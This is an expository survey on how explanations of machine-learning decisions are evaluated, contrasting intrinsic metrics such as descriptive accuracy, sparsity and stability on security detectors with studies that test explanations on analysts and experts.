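# Judging explanations of machine-learning decisions: the limits of intrinsic metrics and the case for studies with users and experts

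## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what can be asked of it

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, an input and the model's output, and reports which parts of the input led to that output. Research on these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It exists because many of the best-performing models, particularly deep neural networks, use so many learned parameters that even the people who train them cannot see directly why a given input produced a given answer.

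Researchers have not agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some compute a score from the model and the explanation alone. Others test explanations with their intended users or check them against facts established independently of the model. Much of this debate has taken place in computer security, where neural networks now help detect malicious programs, network intrusions and flaws in source code.

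### Why an analyst wants reasons

Suppose an analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, gets an alert that an Android app is malicious. The detector is a neural network that outputs a label, and next to the label the analyst sees ten highlighted features of the app. Those near the top include the permission to send text messages, the permission to read the phone's state, and a call to a function that looks up the SIM card's country. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) found that these three features consistently received high scores in explanations of an Android malware detector. They also fit a known malware family, FakeInstaller, which takes money from victims by secretly texting premium-rate numbers. The analyst can now check whether the app has a legitimate reason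 to send texts.

Without the list, the analyst has to start from the whole app, and there are a lot of alerts. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) puts the number at hundreds or thousands per analyst, and points out that reasons also help afterwards, when someone has to close the hole the attacker used. An analyst who must justify a quarantine needs to know why the detector flagged the file, whether it relied on malicious behaviour or on an accident of its training data, and whether the same reasons would hold for similar files, as Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*

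Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) report in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") that opacity has also slowed industry's adoption of these detectors. But it is probably not the main obstacle. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, and most named limited effectiveness as a key factor holding back adoption, with false alarms as the main complaint. The practitioners also did not always find hand-written detection rules easier to understand, especially rules someone else had written.

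### Feature attribution and the main families of methods

The ten features highlighted for the analyst are the top entries of a feature attribution. The input is a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each permission, function call or web address the detector uses. A feature attribution is a second list of the same length, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$, in which $r_i$ is the relevance of feature $i$ to this one output. A positive $r_i$ means the feature counted towards the prediction, and a negative $r_i$ means it counted against it. Explanations can take other forms, such as a decision rule or the most similar input with the opposite output, but most of the security studies on evaluation deal with attributions.

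White-box methods get the numbers using the network's internal parameters, while black-box methods only feed inputs to the model and record its outputs.

The simplest white-box method takes the gradient, $r_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the output $y$ would move if feature $i$ moved slightly. This can miss important features. A network may rely heavily on a feature and still have a small gradient there, because its output has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

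$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a network's output backwards over the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input features. DeepLIFT works similarly but distributes the difference between that output and the output for a reference input.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a black-box method. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. LEMNA, a variant designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models.

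SHAP also switches features on and off, but it computes Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payout fairly among players. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all possible groups of other features, of how much the output changes when that feature joins the group. The model still needs values for the features outside the group, so whoever runs SHAP has to choose a rule for filling them in. Mohseni and colleagues stress that different rules give different attributions for the same model and file.

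Programs need slightly different treatment because detectors that search source code for flaws often represent it as a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, and the edges record syntax, order of execution and data flow. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) describes explainers built for this case. GNNExplainer looks for the part of the graph that carries the most information about the prediction. PGExplainer trains a separate network to pick out such parts, so it doesn't have to start again for every graph. Graph-LRP traces relevance along paths through the graph.

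### How far the methods disagree

If all these procedures gave roughly the same top ten, an analyst could pick whichever ran fastest. Warnecke and colleagues checked this first. They took six methods (gradients, IG, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) and compared the top features that each returned for the same predictions. Their measure of overlap between methods $i$ and $j$ is the number of shared features among the top $k$, divided by $k$:

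$$\text{overlap}(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of the $k$ features that method $i$ ranks highest. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no features.

A published set of lists shows how this works. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in another survey titled *SoK*, trained a network to recognise malicious PDF files and listed the ten features that each of eight methods ranked highest. Counting the shared entries gives:

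| Pair of methods | Shared features out of 10 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| IG and DeepLIFT | 10 | 1.0 |
| IG and SHAP | 6 | 0.6 |
| LIME and SHAP | 3 | 0.3 |
| IG and LIME | 1 | 0.1 |

The detector used 135 features. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 135 would have an average overlap of 10/135, or about 0.07, so IG and LIME agreed barely more than they would by chance on these files. The LIME list includes two counts of JavaScript elements, which malicious PDFs often contain. The IG list includes neither, and its top three features are the positions of images in the file.

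Across their four detectors, Warnecke and colleagues found that explanation methods differed considerably in the features they ranked highest. For VulDeePecker, a network that detects flaws in C and C++ code, every method produced a different top ten. The researchers concluded that one method cannot simply replace another. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, because LIME, SHAP and LEMNA rely on random alterations of the input. When the researchers ran each of these methods repeatedly on the same input, the average overlap between runs was below 0.5 on every detector. Gradients, IG and LRP are deterministic and scored 1, so noise cannot explain the differences among those three.

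The problem also occurs outside security. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviews also support the choice of measure, because the data scientists typically looked at the top five to ten features, and 24 of the 25 thought that the raw relevance numbers from different methods were not comparable. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either relied on something arbitrary, such as a favourite method, or indicated that they did not know what to do.

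Their measurements show how much the choice of features matters. On images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP had an overlap of 0.95. On single pixels, the rankings from IG and from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001. For a dataset with only seven features, they compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the overlap is always at least 0.6, and a value that looks decent may be little evidence that the methods agree.

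Recent work still finds this disagreement. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared 66 pairs of set-ups on each of four intrusion datasets and found that the average overlap between their top five features ranged from 0.17 to 0.32. Many of those pairs differ in detector as well as explanation method, so the methods account for only part of the disagreement. But when they held the network fixed on one of the datasets, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14.

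Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of them compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while a Shapley value describes the effect of the feature's presence, averaged over many groups of other features. The paper proposes that before reporting a real disagreement, investigators first confirm that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features, and then measure each method's approximation error. This is sensible, but an analyst with room for only one list of ten features still has to decide which quantity is worth looking at.

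### Four different questions about one explanation

That decision depends on what the explanation is for, and people who call an explanation "good" or "accurate" can mean at least four things.

People may want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what the model relied on. Many authors call this fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a local version, in which the explanation has to match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. Mohseni and colleagues prove that one common form of SHAP, which fills in missing features according to how features occur together in the data, can assign relevance to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a detector uses only feature B, and B tends to occur together with feature R. The average score over all files is 0.5, the average over files with this value of R is 0.8, and the file being explained scores 0.9.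 Their formula then gives R a relevance of (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15 and leaves 0.25 for B, although changing R would never change the output. This is defensible as a description of the data, but an analyst who reads it as a description of the detector will be misled.

An explanation can be judged separately on whether the parts it marks match the real cause in the world, which Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) call veracity in *Hunting for Truth*. For a detector of software flaws, this means that the highlighted lines should relate to the flaw. They show three explanations of one vulnerability in Libxml2, a library for reading XML files, where a string length overflows and a later copying operation writes past the end of its buffer. One method marks a line right next to the crash, another marks the line that stores the bad length and an irrelevant line, and the third marks the overflowing counter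 and an unrelated return statement. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) also treats the two issues separately. It first examines whether explanations describe the detector's behaviour, then whether they locate the statements that trigger or fix the vulnerability.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Bhusal and colleagues showed their PDF lists to a security expert with more than ten years of experience, who immediately said that only the lists headed by the average image position were usable and the rest should be discarded. The expert was judging the lists against prior knowledge of malware. If the network had relied on other features, this test would have rejected the faithful lists and kept the unfaithful ones.

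Finally, an explanation can be judged by its usefulness, which is whether people do a task better with it than without it. Testing this requires a task and a way to measure performance on it. An explanation can also make people do worse. Some of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worried, for instance, that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

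In a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation has one of these properties without the other. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word predicted the class well in the training data. The explanation was apparently faithful to the model, but it was worthless as an account of what makes a post atheist, since a header has nothing to do with religion. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the real task is called an artefact.

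An odd-looking explanation may be faithful to a bad model or unfaithful to a good one, and the list alone does not show which. Here the word counts settled the question, because they showed where the classifier could have learned the pattern.

### Model users and model designers

How useful the "Posting" explanation was depended on who read it. It helped the person who built the classifier by exposing a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden and suggesting a repair, which was to strip the headers. That was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters. For someone who only wanted to know whether to believe the label on one post, the explanation gave a reason for doubt but no information about the post's subject.

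Nadeem and colleagues call these two people the model designer and the model user. The designer builds and tests the model, and reads explanations to check whether it works as intended. The user acts on the output of a finished model, and is often a security expert with no training in machine learning. Nadeem and colleagues also include the adversary, who studies explanations to learn how to evade the detector.

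Practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues described both needs. Ten of the 18 wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Lists of features served the first purpose fairly well. For the second, participants asked for more context, such as links to earlier incidents, what the attacker might be after, and which addresses to block.

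A designer therefore benefits most from faithfulness, even when the explanation looks absurd. Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four detectors they examined, including a count of US-letter-sized boxes in PDF files, and a designer would want an explanation to show such artefacts. An analyst with a queue of alerts can do little with the box count except trust the detector less. A pointer to the harmful part of the file is more helpful, and the analyst may not care much whether the network used that part. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) goes further in this direction and studies language models that explain in prose why a file is malicious, connecting its technical traces to the attacker's intent. Such an account can be correct about the file without describing how any detector reached its verdict.

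The same person can be both a user and a designer. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of a malware analyst, who acts as a user when reading an explanation to see why the model classified a program as malicious, and as a designer when reading one to trace why it got other programs wrong.

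## The case for scoring explanations without people

A model designer can partly test whether an explanation is faithful without asking people to judge it. If the explanation correctly identifies the features the model relied on, removing those features should change the model's output, and a program can check whether it does. Scores that need only the model and the explanation are called intrinsic metrics.

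Intrinsic metrics have practical advantages. A program can score thousands of explanations, another laboratory can repeat the test, and researchers can compare rival methods on exactly the same inputs. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports running five such metrics on a machine with 14 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, hardware within reach of any research group. Controlled studies with human users are difficult to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes.

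The more interesting claim for scoring explanations without people is that people are the wrong judges of faithfulness, however many a researcher can afford to recruit. Cost alone would be a weak argument, because a better test can be worth the extra expense.

### Why people should not judge faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about models that process language, argues that people can know an explanation matches a model's reasoning only if they already understand that reasoning, in which case they don't need the explanation. Someone who doesn't understand the model can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to solve the problem, and that comparison measures plausibility.

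Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out answer keys written by people, such as words that annotators have underlined as evidence for a label. Models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should show the bad reason behind it. That explanation would score lower against an answer key because it shows the bad reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg even reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting random content words in a text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. These explanations help users but are completely unfaithful, because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg accept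 that user performance matters where the aim is to help users, but they treat that as a separate question.

Confusing how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning can do harm. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" describes a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no cause for doubt.

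The argument is strong against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, but it doesn't rule out every test that involves people. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The score depends on whether the prediction matches the model's actual output, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation. The argument also assumes that nobody understands the model, which is untrue of models small enough to build by hand. Researchers still rely on the argument within those limits. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, cites it when choosing how to evaluate explanations of a clinical model.

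An experiment on the model can replace human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, which removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. They point out that erasure assumes the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. It is more helpful to know how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, which requires a numerical score.

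### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

Warnecke and colleagues turned erasure into a score for security systems, which they call descriptive accuracy. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ the input and $c$ the class that the network originally predicted. The score is

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest. The result is the score left for the original class once those features are gone. If they mattered to the network, little of the score remains, so a lower value is better.

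Sparsity matters because an analyst can take in a whole image at a glance but cannot read through hundreds of features. To measure it, Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, build a normalised histogram $h$ of them, and compute the "mass around zero":

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(t) = \int_{-t}^{t} h(s)\, ds$$

This is the share of features whose relevance lies within $t$ of zero. A sparse explanation gives most features almost no relevance, so the curve rises steeply near $t = 0$. The area under the curve from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ summarises it in one number, and higher is better. A feature with scaled relevance $r_i$ counts towards the curve from $t = |r_i|$ onwards, so it contributes $1 - |r_i|$. Averaged over all features, this makes the area one minus the average absolute relevance.

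Take a toy malware detector that starts from a score of 0.05 and adds a fixed amount for each of five features. An app with all five scores 0.95 for "malicious". Three explanations of that score might look like this:

| Feature | Amount added | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends texts | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Looks up SIM country | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
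| Reads phone state | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Uses the internet | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Needs a touchscreen | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Explanation A ranks "sends texts" first. Setting that feature to zero leaves a score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. Removing the second and third features leaves 0.25 and then 0.10, so the average over the three steps is 0.28. Explanation C ranks the touchscreen first, and removing it leaves the full 0.95. The next two removals leave 0.90 and 0.75, for a much worse average of 0.87. Explanation B ranks the features in the same order as A, so its average is also 0.28.

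For sparsity, the relevance values in A have an average size of 1.9/5 = 0.38, so the area is 0.62. B gets 0.20 because it marks everything, and C scores best at 0.74.

So the sparsest explanation is the one that is wrong about the detector, and B is as accurate as A but does not help an analyst narrow down the list. This can happen because descriptive accuracy depends only on the order of the features, while the mass around zero depends only on the sizes of the relevance values, regardless of which features have them. Warnecke and colleagues state that the two metrics "are not correlated" and that an effective explanation must do well on both.

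Sparsity is also a share of the features rather than a count. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* that 10 relevant features out of 100 and 50 out of 500 are equally sparse by this measure, although people can interpret a list of 10 far more easily.

Readers who compare papers need to check whether a higher or lower score for descriptive accuracy is better. Warnecke and colleagues report the score that remains after features are removed, so lower is better, and removing the first feature in explanation A gives 0.50. Later papers report the drop, which would be 0.45 here, so higher is better. Ganz and colleagues, in their 2021 study of graph networks, remove a percentage of the nodes and record how far the model's accuracy falls over the whole test set. A value of 0.8 would be poor in Warnecke's paper but extraordinarily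 good in Ganz's. Language researchers use a similar measure called comprehensiveness, where higher also means more faithful, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, describe leaving out the top features in both training and testing, and count a larger loss of accuracy as better. Retraining produces a new model, which may learn to rely on other features. Their score is therefore better evidence of whether the task requires a feature than of whether the original model used it.

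### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues applied the metrics to four detectors that they rebuilt from earlier publications:

- Drebin+ detects malicious Android apps from features such as permissions and network addresses, with a dataset of 129,013 apps.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files.
- DAMD also detects Android malware, but it reads the raw instructions of the app, and a single app can contain more than half a million of them. Its dataset has 2,123 apps.
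- VulDeePecker looks for flaws in 39,757 snippets of C and C++ code, each cut or padded to 50 tokens.

The rebuilt detectors classified between 91% and 99% of their test samples correctly. The way the researchers removed a feature depended on the kind of input. They set the features of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ to zero, replaced DAMD's instructions with an instruction that does nothing, and replaced code tokens with vectors of zeros.

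Averaged over the four detectors, the results were:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
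| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The accuracy and sparsity figures are areas under curves, as in the toy example. The original class's score averaged 0.431 as the researchers removed the features that IG ranked highest, and 0.823 when they used SHAP's ranking, so many of the features SHAP ranked highly made little difference to these networks. The sparsity figures correspond to an average scaled relevance per feature of about 0.11 for IG and 0.24 for SHAP.

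These averages hide a lot of variation. On VulDeePecker, LIME was slightly more accurate than IG (0.571 against 0.574). On DAMD, only IG and LRP had much effect on the network; they scored about 0.50, while every other method scored above 0.85. Plain gradients on DAMD were a real case of explanation C, with excellent sparsity (0.949) but poor accuracy (0.858).

A sample of GoldDream, a family of Android malware that records incoming texts and calls and sends them to an outside server, shows why sparsity matters to an analyst. When only features with a scaled relevance above 0.2 were counted, LRP marked 14 instructions, few enough for an analyst to read, while LEMNA marked 2,048.

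Warnecke and colleagues recommend IG or LRP to anyone with access to the network's parameters, and LIME to anyone without it. For people without access, they also tried training a copy of the detector on its outputs and explaining the copy. The top ten features from LRP on the copies overlapped with those for the original by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. This overlap was higher than that of the black-box methods, but the copies were still far from a substitute for the real network.

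The recommendation doesn't hold for every model. Ganz and colleagues tested explanation methods on three graph networks that detect software flaws, with randomly generated explanations as a control. On Devign, IG had the best descriptive accuracy, with a drop of 0.31, but a sparsity of only 0.15. On ReVeal, the random explanations did better than IG, with a drop of 0.18 compared with 0.14. Shreekumar and colleagues found SHAP sparser than IG on four of their five security datasets, which reverses the 2020 ranking.

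This is a reason to want inexpensive metrics, even though it may also seem to count against them. If no method is best everywhere, designers have to repeat the comparison for each new model, and few could afford to assemble a panel of experts every time. Random explanations are also a very useful control, and adding them takes almost no extra work.

### Completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness

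Warnecke and colleagues added four further criteria because security tools face attackers and heavy workloads.

An explanation method is complete if it returns a meaningful explanation for every possible input. Black-box methods can fail this test because they learn from altered copies of the input, and they have nothing to learn from if the detector gives nearly all the copies the same label. For one harmless app, SHAP returned a list of zeros. *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier study, counts an input as badly explained when fewer than 5% of its copies switch class. By that standard, 66.3% of the Drebin+ samples lacked a proper explanation, and the average over the four detectors was 33.2%. Nearly all of the failures on Drebin+ were harmless apps, because switching off features at random rarely makes a harmless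 app look malicious, though it can easily do the reverse.

Stability is the overlap between explanations from repeated runs on the same input. The highest overlap among LIME, SHAP and LEMNA was 0.480, for LIME on Drebin+. On DAMD, the overlap among the top 50 features was 0.040 for LIME and 0.007 for SHAP, so repeated runs selected almost entirely different features.

The ceiling of 0.5 does not hold on every dataset. Shreekumar and colleagues measured 0.771 for SHAP and 0.704 for LEMNA on a phishing dataset. That dataset has only 38 features, so two random lists of ten would overlap by about 0.26. On PDF files with 135 features, they measured 0.170 for SHAP.

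An explanation method is efficient if it does not delay an expert's work. LEMNA clearly fails this test, since it needed about an hour for the largest app in the DAMD dataset. A method is robust if an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction, for instance by altering the input so that the label stays the same but the explanation becomes one the attacker has chosen. Warnecke and colleagues reviewed published attacks instead of measuring robustness themselves, and concluded that none of the methods is robust, although the attacks require access to parts of the system and could break an input such as program code.

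A good result on one of these criteria is weak evidence by itself. Any deterministic method gets a perfect stability score, whatever it returns. Shreekumar and colleagues built a detector that produces its own explanations. When they removed a term from its training objective, the detector gave every feature of every sample in the phishing data a relevance of zero, and its stability was still 1.0.

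### What the researchers found by reading the explanations

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as a security analyst would, which is how they found the artefacts. Drebin+ treated an app as harmless if it used the touchscreen, appeared in the phone's launcher and had permission to use the internet, although malicious apps often have these features too. For Mimicus+, the most important signs of malware were counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones, so an attacker might escape detection by leaving it out. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equality signs. The researchers also count DAMD among the detectors with artefacts, but the only examples they describe for it are sequences of instructions that match the malware's behaviour.

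Descriptive accuracy could not have shown that any of these were artefacts. An explanation that ranks the touchscreen feature highly scores well if removing that feature changes the output, whether or not the feature is connected to malware. Recognising the problem requires someone who knows that a touchscreen is no sign of a safe app.

A defender of intrinsic metrics can accept all of this and still argue that people should not score explanations. On this view, the metrics are for choosing a method that reports what the model relies on, and an expert then reads the reports to judge the model. If experts chose the method by how sensible its explanations looked, they might well prefer one that left out the touchscreen, and they would then miss the fault in the detector.

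Warnecke's later description of the metric fits this division of labour. The 2020 paper says that descriptive accuracy reflects how accurately a method captures the relevant features of a prediction. The thesis says, more modestly, that the metric reflects "the impact of features with high relevance on the prediction". Whether the removal test measures even that impact is a separate dispute.

### Automatic evaluation in 2025 and 2026

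Security researchers have continued to evaluate explanations this way. Arreche and Abdallah applied all six criteria to IG, LRP and DeepLIFT on three datasets of network intrusions. Shreekumar and colleagues scored ten or more methods on fidelity, sparsity, stability and speed, with no human participants. Their fidelity score combines three experiments: randomising the top features to check whether the label changes, randomising all the other features to check whether it stays the same, and transplanting the top features into a sample of another class to check whether that sample takes on the original label. They warn against judging explanations by sparsity alone. LEMNA had the sparsest explanations of the PDF detector, at 0.970, but generally did worse on fidelity.

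Outside security, toolkits have made such tests routine. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) report in *XAI-Units* that the software package Quantus collects over 30 metrics. They consider these metrics a rough indication at best, because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network. Their benchmark therefore uses small networks that they built by hand, for which the correct relevance values are often known in advance. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a programmer's unit test checks one function.

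One of these tests covers features for which a value of zero is informative, such as a heart rate of zero in a model that predicts heart disease. IG usually uses a baseline of zeros. A heart rate of zero matches that baseline, so IG assigns it no relevance, however much the network depends on it. Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to find a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods, which a panel of users would be unlikely to notice.

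*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses another idea from software testing to check whether explanations behave as they should across a set of models that perform about equally well. On a dataset of Californian house prices, SHAP's rank-based faithfulness score was between 0.58 and 0.66 for these models, while random relevance values scored about zero.

The furthest extension is to train on the metric. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, start from the insertion curve, which is descriptive accuracy in reverse. It begins with a fully masked input and restores the features in order of relevance. The score is the average, over all steps, of how closely the model's output matches the original:

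$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta(x, x_{\text{top } i})$$

Here $x_{\text{top } i}$ is the input with only its $i$ highest-ranked features restored, and $\delta$ measures the match. Most explanation methods are rules of thumb that researchers score afterwards. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network to produce rankings that maximize this quantity. They can do this only because a program computes it. On image classifiers, their method had higher faithfulness on average than the methods they compared it with. It also did well on metrics it was not trained for, which is more informative because it was trained to do well on the faithfulness test.

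They state that any score based on a single ranking requires the best set of three features to contain the best set of two, and so on for every size. Suppose feature C alone restores 60% of the output, while A and B restore 10% each on their own but 90% together, more than any other pair. The best single feature is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can be right at both sizes.

Another argument for automatic scoring is that research itself is being automated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model runs its own experiments to explain what components of other language models do. The system made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools over six tasks, and the researchers call manual evaluation at this scale impractical.

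Haklay and colleagues first compared the system's explanations with those published by human experts, but found that the published explanations were a doubtful standard. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous token in the text, yet in a check of 150 examples, that token received the most attention in only 42%. The system's language model also showed signs of having memorised published findings for at least one task, so agreement with the experts did not always mean that it had worked out the explanation itself. They propose instead an intrinsic metric that requires no expert judgement and is based on whether components can replace one another in the model being explained. They call it an initial step and say that it does not solve all the problems they found.

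## The case for testing explanations on the people who use them

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help its reader understand a decision. Nadeem and colleagues trained a model to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The model raised a false alarm about one connection, and SHAP attributed the alarm largely to two features: a connection state encoded as 54, and the 186 bytes that the source had sent. The model may well have relied on both, but they don't show an analyst why it got this connection wrong. Nadeem and colleagues found the reason only by checking the training data, where both values occurred almost exclusively in malicious traffic. An analyst handling many alerts may not have that data, or the time to search it.

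Descriptive accuracy would not register this problem, because no reader takes part in the measurement.

### An explanation needs a reader

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". By that definition, a researcher who says that a method explains a detector is claiming that people who read the method's output should understand the detector better or manage a task they could not manage before. Measurements of the network alone cannot support that claim, so researchers have to test the explanations on people.

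Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. The sender can confirm that the signal went out, but must ask the receiver whether it arrived and made sense. They found that researchers who skip this check often take an explanation's clarity for granted because it is short or uses ordinary language, but they point out that people regularly fail to understand short texts in their own language.

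This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people's reactions are poor evidence of what a model relied on, but measurements of the model are equally poor evidence of what people understood. Researchers go wrong when they measure an explanation's faithfulness and claim that it is useful, or the reverse.

In some cases, a user study would add little. Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems, such as those that sort post by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have tested the system enough to trust it. Suh and colleagues accept that scientists who use explanations to discover a principle can often check the principle directly.

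A model designer looking for artefacts is in a similar position. The botnet detector also relied on when a connection started. When Nadeem and colleagues moved the start of one harmless connection back by four weeks, the model's rating changed from 65% likely to be malicious to 94% likely to be harmless. After they removed this feature and another artefact, the source port, and retrained the model, its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. They count this as an improvement because the higher figure depended on patterns peculiar to the dataset. An experiment on the model confirmed what the explanation had suggested, so it would not matter if analysts found the explanation baffling.

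So the argument has most force where researchers build explanations for model users.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real job or a shortened version of it. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher checks whether doctors diagnose better with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the machine's explanations with ones that people have written for the same task, which is a demanding baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the objective itself. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) takes a step toward it with a controlled study in which security analysts worked with several styles of explanation, including confidence bars, written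 reasons and controls for asking what would change the result.

Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the job with a simpler task that keeps its essence. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the researcher can isolate one factor, such as which explanations people still understand under severe time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

- Participants see two explanations and choose the better one.
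- Participants predict the model's output, as in the forward simulation that Jacovi and Goldberg also list.
- Participants see an input, an explanation and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

When people choose between two explanations, they express a preference, so this design mostly measures plausibility. The other designs have right answers, which the researcher can get from the model.

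Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as the length of an explanation, as a proxy for its quality. Descriptive accuracy and sparsity are measures of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such measures, especially when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical, but consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the property being measured. For example, showing that a new method marks fewer features than its rivals counts as progress only if researchers have already found that people do better with fewer features.

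Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Warnecke and colleagues ranked IG above SHAP on descriptive accuracy without participants. To claim that analysts make better decisions with IG than with SHAP, researchers would have to study analysts making decisions with each.

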